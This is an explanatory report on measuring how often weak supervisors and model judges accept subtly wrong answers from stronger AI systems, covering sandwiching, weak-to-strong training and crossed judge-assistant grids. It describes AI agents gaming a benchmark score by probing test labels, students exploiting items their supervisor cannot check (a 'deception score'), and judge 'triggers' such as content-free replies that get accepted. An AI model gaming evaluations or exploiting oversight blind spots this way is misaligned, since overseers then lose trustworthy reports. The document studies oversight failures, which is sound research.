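# Measuring how often a weak supervisor accepts subtly wrong answers from a stronger assistant

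## What is measured, and why accuracy does not show it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system, here called the *assistant*, that is better at a task than its supervisor. The supervisor may be a person or a weaker model, and has to decide which of the assistant's answers to accept without being able to work each one out independently. Researchers can directly measure one part of this problem, the share of wrong answers that the supervisor accepts. Subtle errors matter most here because nothing in the wording reveals the mistake.

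*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of such an error in grade-school arithmetic. The task is to find how many pictures three children drew altogether, given that Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. Wang gave the problem and the solution to a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and asked whether the final answer was correct. The second model accepted it. A model that checks answers without access to the answer key (the trusted labels marking which answers are right) is a *model judge*. This judge was almost five times the size of the model that wrote the answer, so a supervisor can miss a simple addition error even when it is the larger model.

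### Two rates and a baseline

To measure how often errors get through, a researcher needs many answers and an answer key, because a single accepted error doesn't reveal the rate. The researcher then counts four outcomes, which are right answers accepted, right answers rejected, wrong answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. The counts below come from an invented example with 1,000 answers, of which 750 are right. The supervisor accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones.

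| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 675 | 75 | 750 |
| Answer is wrong | 150 | 100 | 250 |

The *true acceptance rate* is the share of right answers that the supervisor accepts, here 675 out of 750, or 90%. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the supervisor accepts, here 150 out of 250, or 60%. Many papers, including Wang's, call the false acceptance rate the false positive rate. Others report its complement, the true negative rate, which is 40% here.

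Both rates differ from accuracy, which is the share of all 1,000 decisions that were correct: (675 + 100) / 1,000, or 77.5%. The false acceptance rate also differs from the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 150 out of 825, or 18%. That share matters to someone who uses the accepted answers, but both it and accuracy depend on the assistant as well as the supervisor.

Suppose the assistant improves until 95% of its answers are right, while the supervisor stays the same. The supervisor now accepts 855 of 950 right answers and 30 of 50 wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 87.5%, and only 3.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. Both figures improve even though the supervisor still accepts 60% of the errors. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score higher than the supervisor, at 95%. This *accept-everything baseline* always equals the share of the assistant's answers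 that are right. In the first case it was 75%, and the supervisor beat it by 2.5 points.

A little algebra gives the point where the supervisor stops beating it. Write p for the error prevalence (the share of the assistant's answers that are wrong), T for the true acceptance rate and F for the false acceptance rate. Then

accuracy = (1 − p) × T + p × (1 − F)

and the baseline is 1 − p. The supervisor does better than the baseline only if p × (1 − F) is larger than (1 − p) × (1 − T), that is, if the wrong answers it catches outnumber the right answers it throws away. With T at 90% and F at 60%, that requires an error prevalence above 20%. Below that level this supervisor lowers the score by checking at all, although it may still be worth having if an accepted error does more damage than a rejected right answer. (People's behaviour may itself change when errors become rare; the arithmetic assumes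 that it does not.)

### Discrimination and leniency

One fix is to use balanced accuracy, the average of the true acceptance rate and the share of wrong answers rejected, which does not depend on error prevalence. The supervisor in the example scores 65% with either assistant, and a supervisor who accepts everything always scores 50%. But a supervisor who accepts nearly everything and one who rejects nearly everything can still have the same balanced accuracy. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a related problem, deciding when a model should call a software tool. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on one benchmark. The first rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the second called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

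Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgements from noisy evidence, separates the two things that accuracy mixes. Imagine that every answer leaves the supervisor with some impression of soundness. Right answers leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the supervisor accepts whatever falls above some line. *Discrimination* is how far apart the two groups lie. *Leniency* is how low the supervisor puts the line. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the two acceptance rates are enough to work out both:

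d′ = z(T) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(T) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a rate into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(90%) is about 1.28. The supervisor in the example therefore has a d′ of about 1.03 and a c of about −0.77. A d′ of zero would mean it could not tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means the line is below the midpoint between the two groups, on the lenient side.

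Now hold discrimination at 1.03 and move only the line:

| c | True acceptance | False acceptance | Accuracy, 75% of answers right | Accuracy, 95% of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| −0.77 | 90% | 60% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| −1.07 | 94% | 71% | 78.0% | 91.1% |
| −2.86 | over 99.9% | 99% | 75.2% | 95.0% |

The third row gives the best accuracy this supervisor can reach with the weaker assistant, and the fourth gives the best it can reach with the stronger one. Tuning the supervisor for accuracy alone would therefore make it accept 99% of the stronger assistant's errors.

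Experiments find that the line can move while discrimination stays put, in both directions. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in d′. But c was 0.19 lower among people who saw a bare recommendation, and 0.34 lower when an explanation came with it, so they needed less evidence before they said that the theme was there. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, and their c was no different. (The c here concerns saying yes to a theme, which is not quite the same as saying yes to the AI.)

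*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite shift in five model judges that checked restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. The researchers varied how much detail the assistant gave about the checks it had supposedly made. As the detail grew, the judges became stricter. They still caught practically every error, but their true acceptance rate fell from 61% to 40%, which lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70. Accuracy alone would suggest that they had become worse at the job. The paper treats rejection as the positive response, so a "hit" is a caught error and a negative c means a judge is readier to reject. Converting to acceptance flips the sign of c and leaves d′ unchanged.

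Their d′ figures, which run from about 2.3 to 2.7, need some care because z is infinite when a supervisor accepts none or all of the answers in a group. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) also recommends, adds one half to the number of accepted answers and one to the total. A supervisor who accepts 20 right answers out of 20 then gets a rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%, instead of 100%. When the judges miss no errors, the estimate of d′ depends on this correction and on the number of items, so the fall in true acceptance is the more reliable part of the result.

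Leniency is also hard to compare across studies. Dong and colleagues point out that a c estimated from right-or-wrong labels is relative to the benchmark's mix of examples, and that different benchmarks have no common zero point. The estimate also includes any bias toward a particular answer word. When they reworded their questions so that "no" meant going ahead, they found that nearly all the apparent caution of four of the 16 models they tested came from a preference for answering "no". A judge that replies yes or no about an answer's correctness could have the same bias.

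Some papers define leniency differently. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), in which judges tick off items on a checklist, defines it as the judge's average total minus the true total. If we apply the same subtraction to whole answers, the supervisor in the example looks lenient with the first assistant (825 accepted, 750 right) and severe with the second (885 accepted, 950 right), although its behaviour has not changed. The c from signal detection theory is −0.77 in both cases.

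How lenient should a supervisor be? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula, which sets a threshold on the strength of the evidence. A supervisor should reject an answer when its impression is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one, where

β = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (stakes on a right answer ÷ stakes on a wrong answer)

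The stakes on a right answer are the value of accepting it plus the harm of rejecting it, and the stakes on a wrong answer are the value of catching it plus the harm of letting it through. If the two are equal, β is 3 for the assistant that is right 75% of the time and 19 for the one that is right 95% of the time, which gives the last two rows of the table. If the stakes are ten times as high on a wrong answer as on a right one, β drops to 0.3 and 1.9.

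The supervisor in the example in effect uses a threshold of 2.2. At the higher stakes, that is far too lenient for the weaker assistant and about right for the stronger one. In this framework, over-reliance means using a threshold too lenient for the stakes, which the false acceptance rate alone cannot establish. The remedy also depends on d′, which measures how well the supervisor discriminates between right and wrong answers. With a d′ of 1.03, meeting the 0.3 threshold would mean rejecting about three quarters of the weaker assistant's right answers, so improving the supervisor's discrimination would help more than making the supervisor stricter. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same theory to people who oversee AI systems, covering unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones.

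### Where the answer key comes from

These measurements require someone who knows which answers are wrong, and the supervisor is assumed not to. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes a way around this, called *sandwiching*. Researchers pick a task on which the assistant is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the assistant, and the more capable group provides the standard. In one of Cotra's examples, expert engineers first train a coding model with their own feedback, and then people who cannot code try to match the result by some other process. In another, people who know very little economics or physics supervise long answers in those fields. In a third, people who barely know French supervise translations between English and French.

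The experts must take no part until the end, when they score the outcome. In an early study of this kind, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) bar the non-experts from using any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. Otherwise the experiment would measure a kind of supervision that won't be available when there are no experts. Bowman and colleagues also allow a cheaper version in which existing labels on a test set replace the experts, and a researcher can use these labels to fill in the two-by-two table directly. The supervisor's ignorance can also be artificial, for instance when participants get five minutes for a story that takes at least fifteen to read.

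Labels can also be wrong. Wang's answer key was a program that compared final numbers. Of 300 answers that the program had marked wrong and a judge had accepted, 17 were right, because the program had extracted a later number in the text instead of the final answer.

Researchers also need wrong answers, which can contain natural or planted errors. A *natural error* is a mistake the assistant made while trying to be right. A *planted error* is one that the experimenters inserted or told the assistant to argue for, as Chen and colleagues did with restaurants that broke exactly one of the user's criteria. Planted errors are easy to count and balance, but they may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

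Sandwiching works only while some person or answer key is more accurate than the assistant. In an appendix, Cotra considers models that outperform every human at a task and is very unsure how anyone would check them. She starts by assuming that methods that worked in sandwiching experiments have a good chance of continuing to work. A measured false acceptance rate applies to such models only to the extent that this assumption holds.

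### Three ways to train on a supervisor's judgements

Some studies only count the supervisor's acceptances and do not train the assistant. Others fine-tune the assistant on the supervisor's judgements. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a set of examples, so that its outputs come to resemble them. If a weak supervisor labelled the examples, the assistant can learn the supervisor's mistakes too.

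In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their verdicts, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Cotra's main example is a 2020 project by Stiennon and colleagues on summaries of Reddit posts. The trained model's summaries were better than the ones the posters had written. But when the researchers optimized too hard for the reward, the summaries became repetitive and sometimes offensive, and they had to add a penalty for straying too far from human examples.

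A developer can also use a model judge's score as the reward instead of human ratings, as Wang did. A wrong answer that the judge scores highly receives about as much reward as a right one. The answer that gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 received a reward of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

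## Fine-tuning a strong model on a weak model's labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the experiment that most later work on training with a weaker supervisor's labels follows. The OpenAI team used a small language model in place of a human supervisor, which let them vary the capability gap freely and use any task that already had an answer key.

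### The procedure and its score

The experiment has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on the true labels for half of a dataset. This model is the supervisor.
2. Use it to label the other half. On the language tasks each label is a probability, for example a 70% chance that an answer is correct.
3. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on those labels. This larger model, the *student*, takes the place of the assistant.
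4. Fine-tune a second copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*, an estimate of how well the larger model could do with perfect supervision.

The researchers then test all three models on new items and compute the *performance gap recovered*:

recovered gap = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) ÷ (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

A score of 0 means the student performs the same as its supervisor, and a score of 1 means it performs as well as it would have if trained on true labels. A negative score means the student is worse than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues expected students to do better than their supervisors because a large pretrained model already has much of the knowledge a task needs, so it mainly needs the labels to learn which task to do.

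Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The student beat its supervisor in almost every setting. Across 22 language datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the figure ranged from about zero with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in capability. Students did worst when trained as reward models for a chatbot, usually recovering about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on reward models, so Burns and colleagues concluded that it would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

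### How many errors the student copies

The recovered gap doesn't fix how many of the supervisor's errors the student has learned. Take 100 questions with two possible answers each. The supervisor gets 60 right, the ceiling model 90 and the student 78, so the recovered gap is 18 ÷ 30, or 0.6. The student's 22 errors could still fall in very different places:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
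| Accuracy | 78% | 78% |
| Performance gap recovered | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Supervisor's 40 errors that the student repeats | 20 (50%) | 10 (25%) |
| New errors | 2 | 12 |
| Questions on which student and supervisor agree | 78% | 58% |

The last row is what Burns and colleagues call *student-supervisor agreement*. They also computed it separately for the items the supervisor got right and the items it got wrong. Agreement on the supervisor's wrong items is the more useful number here, because it is the share of the supervisor's errors that the student repeats. If a study reports only overall agreement and the two accuracies, a reader can still work it out on a two-choice task:

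shared errors = ½ × (agreement + supervisor's error rate + student's error rate − 1)

For Student A this gives ½ × (0.78 + 0.40 + 0.22 − 1), or 20% of all questions.

Some shared errors would occur without any copying. If the student's 22 errors fell at random, about nine would be on questions the supervisor also got wrong, so Student B may have copied nothing. Different models also often fail on the same hard questions. The ceiling model is a useful comparison because it never saw the supervisor's labels, so any errors it shares with the supervisor must have a cause other than copying.

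Under plain fine-tuning, the student's overall agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This can only happen if the student repeats some errors, because there aren't enough correct labels to account for all the matches. But larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller ones, and the drop was especially steep on the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, since larger models had more capacity to fit the labels, including the wrong ones. On chess, agreement and the recovered gap both fell as the student grew, so a student that copies less does not necessarily recover more.

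*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarizes a theoretical result that the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the student's disagreement with the labels, plus a correction term. Analyses of this kind often assume that the student can represent the true answers exactly. Gains in plain accuracy on two-choice questions have no such fixed relation to disagreement. Students A and B both gain 18 points, although A disagrees with the supervisor on 22% of questions and B on 42%.

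Burns and colleagues reduced copying with an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which trains the student partly toward its own current answer:

training target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student predicts that it is correct. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training favors the student's prediction. The researchers raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' errors.

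The same loss also reinforces the student's mistakes when the supervisor is right. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) tested the loss with GPT-2 supervising Qwen-14B. It raised the recovered gap from 46% to 61% on science questions but lowered it from 4% to −11% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The paper's alternative uses the student's own answers only where a classifier predicts that the student can answer correctly. It recovered 65% of the gap on the science questions and 15% on the reading questions, but training the classifier requires true labels from other datasets.

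How much a student copies also depends on what kind of errors the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues built one set of labels whose errors the student could easily reproduce and another, equally accurate, with errors at random. Students learned the reproducible errors and barely improved on their supervisor, while the random errors largely cancelled out. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive an exact version for squared error and a simple type of linear student:

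student's error = its error with true labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 with one group, which is better than the supervisors' average, and 6 with the other, which is worse.

### From copied errors to accepted ones

This design measures how errors pass from the supervisor to the student. It does not measure how often the supervisor accepts the student's errors, because the supervisor finishes labeling before the student answers anything. For many items in Burns and colleagues' language tasks, the supervisor judged whether a given answer to a question was correct, so its mistakes included accepting wrong answers. But those answers came from existing datasets, not from the student.

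A rough estimate for this example assumes that the supervisor accepts exactly the answers it would have given itself. It would then accept 20 of Student A's 22 errors, a false acceptance rate of 91%, and 10 of Student B's 22, or 45%. The supervisor would accept twice as many errors from Student A, even though both students have the same recovered gap.

That guess assumes that the supervisor's judgment doesn't change when it sees the student's answer. It may well change, especially if the student also gives its reasoning; people in Benk and Miller's experiment needed less evidence to report a theme once an AI had recommended an answer. To measure the rate directly, researchers can have the trained student answer new questions, then ask the supervisor to judge its wrong answers, mixed with right ones so that they can calculate acceptance rates for both. Doing the same with the ceiling model's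 answers would help show whether training on the supervisor's labels produces errors that the supervisor is more likely to accept.

### Errors where the supervisor lacks knowledge

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, examined which items a student gets wrong when a second goal competes with the supervisor's labels. The supervisor judged which of two replies was more harmless, and the student learned from 4,000 of these judgements. In one version, the student also received a reward for leaning toward the harmful reply whenever it already preferred that reply. In another, it also trained on 4,000 examples of helpful replies. The researchers then identified the test items the student got wrong under the competing goal but right without it.

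A model counted as knowing an item if, after training on true labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. The *deception score* is the share of the lost items that the strong model knew and the weak one did not. With supervisors from the GPT-2 family and students of up to 6.7 billion parameters, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. The score rose with a stronger student and fell with a stronger supervisor. The pattern held when the student was trained only on which reply the supervisor preferred, without the probabilities.

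It is unclear whether this amounts to deception. A stronger model can answer more items correctly, so more of its losses will fall on items that it can answer and its supervisor can't. Yang and colleagues checked for this effect with the largest GPT-2 as supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the share of such items, which they took as a sign that stronger models are more prone to deceive. The result also fits a simpler explanation, in which the student learns items least firmly where the supervisor is unsure, because the labels there are least reliable, and a competing goal changes those answers first. The researchers similarly acknowledge that they couldn't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels in their runs without a competing goal.

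The deception score also isn't a false acceptance rate. An item counts as unknown to the supervisor even if the supervisor gives the right answer a 60% or 70% chance, and on such items it would probably reject the student's error. Still, the errors were concentrated where the supervisor was least able to notice them. Training only on labels that were both correct and confident did not lower the score. Having the supervisor train a mid-sized model, which then trained the strong one, lowered it somewhat.

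### How well a weak model stands in for a person

Burns and colleagues list two main differences between their setup and people supervising superhuman models. One is that human errors may be easier to imitate. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, whereas the large models in the experiment had trouble reproducing the errors of small ones. To test an extreme case, the researchers added the supervisor's label to every prompt, which made it trivial to copy. The average recovered gap fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The finding that larger students copy their supervisor less may therefore not hold for human supervisors.

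The second difference is that the pretraining data may leak the task. The strong models were pretrained on a great deal of human text, which probably included questions much like the test items, and knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to bring out. A vision experiment avoided most of this problem. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 56.6% accuracy, supervised a newer model that had learned from images without labels. The newer model reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling. So leakage cannot explain the whole effect, at least for images.

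### Methods from 2025 and 2026

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the recovered gap. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The models' task was to predict which chat replies people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

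One of the agents' methods estimates, without an answer key, how often the supervisor labels wrong answers as right and right answers as wrong. It infers these rates from clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model agrees, then corrects the labels before training. The method recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat task. But when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, the gain was half a percentage point, within the noise.

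The agents also found ways to raise the score without using the supervisor. On mathematics, one used the fact that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some changed their prediction on one test item at a time and watched the score, which revealed the true label. The researchers disqualified the hacked entries they detected, but a high recovered gap doesn't guarantee that the student learned anything from its supervisor.

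Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested what happens when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar data. They trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label distorted ones. The student ended up worse than the supervisor with 11 of 19 kinds of distortion. Their remedy trains the student on a weighted mix of several supervisors' labels and adjusts the weights during training. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it had no true labels.

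Without true labels, though, a developer may be unable to tell whether the student has improved on its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are all identical, but the true answers differ. The student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Any method of judging improvement without true labels will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations.

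For errors that a supervisor makes systematically, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, propose describing the supervisor in the prompt. They trained a model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, with a reward that often favoured agreeing with the user. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time the prompt described an evaluator that was not suggestible at all, which the model had never seen in training. Its false positive rate was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. The result varied a lot, and three of nine runs failed to escape the original tendency to agree. (The original model's false positive rate and accuracy add up to exactly 100%, so the rate may be a share of all problems instead of only the wrong answers.)

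A different approach requires less of the supervisor. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had the weak model comment on the strong model's answer, and the strong model then revised it. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the weak model alone solved 40% and the strong model alone solved 72%. With the weak model's comments, the strong model solved 75%. On an instruction-following test, its score rose from 62% to 72%.

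Part of that second gain probably came from the chance to revise. The researchers also reused comments that had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. With these comments, the strong model still passed 88% of the instruction-following items at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 78% without revision and 91% with comments written for each answer. The experiment did not test revision without a comment, so it is unclear how much the critic itself contributed.

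Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model on the weak critic's comments, keeping only those that led to a correct revised answer. The critic doesn't have to accept or reject answers, but the training still needs an answer key to filter out its misleading comments.

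## Model judges tested on fixed sets of answers

Other studies measure false acceptance directly by collecting the assistant's answers and then having model judges accept or reject them. No model is trained during the test, so every judge sees the same answers.

When one judge grades one assistant, a high rate of accepting wrong answers could mean that the judge is poor or that the assistant's errors are hard to spot. The *crossed design* separates these explanations by having every judge grade every assistant's answers, which gives a grid of rates with a row for each judge and a column for each assistant. Comparing rates along a row shows the effect of a stronger assistant on the same judge, and comparing them down a column shows the effect of a stronger judge on the same answers. The cells where the assistant is stronger than its judge matter most for scalable oversight.

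### Fifteen judges and fifteen assistants

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, built such a grid from GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using each model both to answer problems and to judge answers. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions on logic and science. Each model answered every problem 64 times. From each set of 64 answers, the researchers picked eight, four right and four wrong where the model had produced enough of each. The judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

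Strong models fail mostly on hard problems, while weak models also fail on easy ones, so a direct comparison of their errors would confuse the effect of the model with the effect of the problem's difficulty. To avoid this, the researchers calculated false acceptance only on problems that all 15 models had got wrong at least once, using one randomly chosen wrong answer per model for each problem. They repeated the random choice eight times.

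Judges caught a smaller share of the errors as the assistant got stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. The pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly every judge. Acceptance rates for correct answers changed much less. They were mostly above 70% and came close to 100% for the strongest assistants.

This can happen without the judge lowering its standard. Suppose that its true acceptance rate rose from 85% to 98% over the same range (invented figures, but in line with the grid). Then d′ falls from 1.50 to 1.10 and c falls from −0.28 to −1.50. Most of the change is in c, although the judge and its instructions are the same. A simple reading is that all of the stronger model's answers, including the wrong ones, look sounder, so more of them meet the same standard.

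Part of the rise to 83% may come from similarity, because the judge and the stronger assistant are both Qwen models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs within and across model families, using 37 models and nine datasets. Judges that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also calculated how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the assistant's answers overall. For the invented supervisor at the start of this report, that gain is 81.8% − 75%, or 6.8 points. In their study, the gain was largest across families and smallest when a model judged itself.

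A shared model family can't explain the whole pattern, since judges from other families also caught fewer of the strong models' errors. Mistakes in the answer key could add to it, because an answer the key marks wrong is more likely to be right when it comes from a strong model.

### Why a stronger model's errors are harder to catch

In one problem that Zhou and colleagues examine, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick odd primes (25 of the 36 combinations) or both pick 2 (one combination), so the probability is 26/36.

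Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, including the one that gives an odd sum, but then added them all together and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated 26/36 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 and answered 25/36, and nothing later in its solution conflicted with that mistake. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the mistake in its explanation and accepted the answer, although it had solved the problem correctly when judging the weaker model.

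To check whether this was typical, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers. These surface errors were rarer in wrong answers from stronger models. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because many other features of an answer also change with the model's strength. GPT-4.1-mini might also overlook more mistakes in well-organized text.

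*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found a similar pattern in the explanations that models give with their answers. Across seven models and five benchmarks, larger models and those with further training were much more accurate, but their explanations were no better at helping raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Rewording the explanations or adding well-calibrated statements of confidence made little difference. Adding outside information about the subject helped, which suggests that the raters mainly lacked information to check the answers against. Most of the raters were language models, and a small human study served as a check.

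### Problem difficulty and the judge's own ability

Harder problems mainly made judges reject more right answers. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the 15 models solved a problem, and sorted the problems into four equal groups. Judges rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest, as quoted in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers in reinforcement learning. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty.

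The likely reason is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one given. When GPT-4o wrongly rejected an answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases. In one example, it rejected a small model's correct answer of 1/3 because it had calculated 1/5.

This method can do worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a judge always picks a wrong option on a set of three-option questions. It rejects every right answer and accepts a wrong answer whenever that answer matches its own, which happens half the time if the two models choose independently. Its balanced accuracy is 25%, compared with 50% for a judge that accepts everything.

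Overall, models that could solve more problems were better judges, but the size of the benefit depended on difficulty:

- On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the judge's own ability.
- On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off. In one group Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7.
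- On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 0.1. Being able to solve a problem did not guarantee noticing someone else's mistake in it.

GPT-4o, the better judge, caught more errors than Qwen2.5-7B in weak assistants' answers, but the gap narrowed as the assistants improved. On the logic and science questions, both judges caught fewer than half of the strongest assistant's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more of them than GPT-4o did.

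The main result, that error detection fell as assistants got stronger, also held with two judge models that reason at length before answering. In mathematics, it held with a 235-billion-parameter judge and with two other prompts, one with an instruction to solve the problem first.

### The range of rates, and errors with a trigger

Most of the model judges that Gupta and Joshi cover lean toward accepting, but the rates vary widely:

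| Judge and material | False acceptance | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A language model on competition mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| A weak judge on medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| The same comparison on science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% |

In the two bottom rows, a panel of stronger models supplied the answer key, so errors that the whole panel shared do not count.

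Other studies also find that model judges lean toward accepting answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the mistakes made by the three best small judges were accepted wrong answers, although that share also depends on how many wrong answers the judges saw. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. At that ratio, a model that rejects 5% of its right answers would accept about 75% of its wrong ones.

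An average rate is easiest to interpret when errors are *random*, meaning that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Many errors are *systematic*, meaning that they depend on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular phrase. Here, a *trigger* is a feature that makes a judge accept an answer. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges accept replies with no content, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. On such replies, the average false acceptance rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

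Some features of an answer, called triggers here, make a judge much more likely to accept it when it is wrong. A test on fixed answers can miss a trigger that is rare in them. For example, a judge that accepts 5% of ordinary wrong answers and 90% of those with a trigger will accept 5.9% overall if 1% of the wrong answers contain the trigger, and 47.5% if half do. An assistant can learn to produce the trigger during training, so the acceptance rate may rise above the one measured beforehand.

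### When the judge makes the same mistake

A judge that solves each problem and compares its answer with the assistant's will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, with 71 models and four options per question, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In the second, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

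For a judge of this kind,

false acceptance rate = share of the assistant's errors on which the judge also errs × share of those on which both give the same answer

Suppose the judge errs on half of the questions that the assistant gets wrong, and each question has four options. If the judge's errors were spread randomly over the three wrong options, it would choose the same wrong answer as the assistant on 17% of those questions. If 60% of its errors matched the assistant's, the rate would be 30%.

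Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. However, a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error, probably more often for accurate models.

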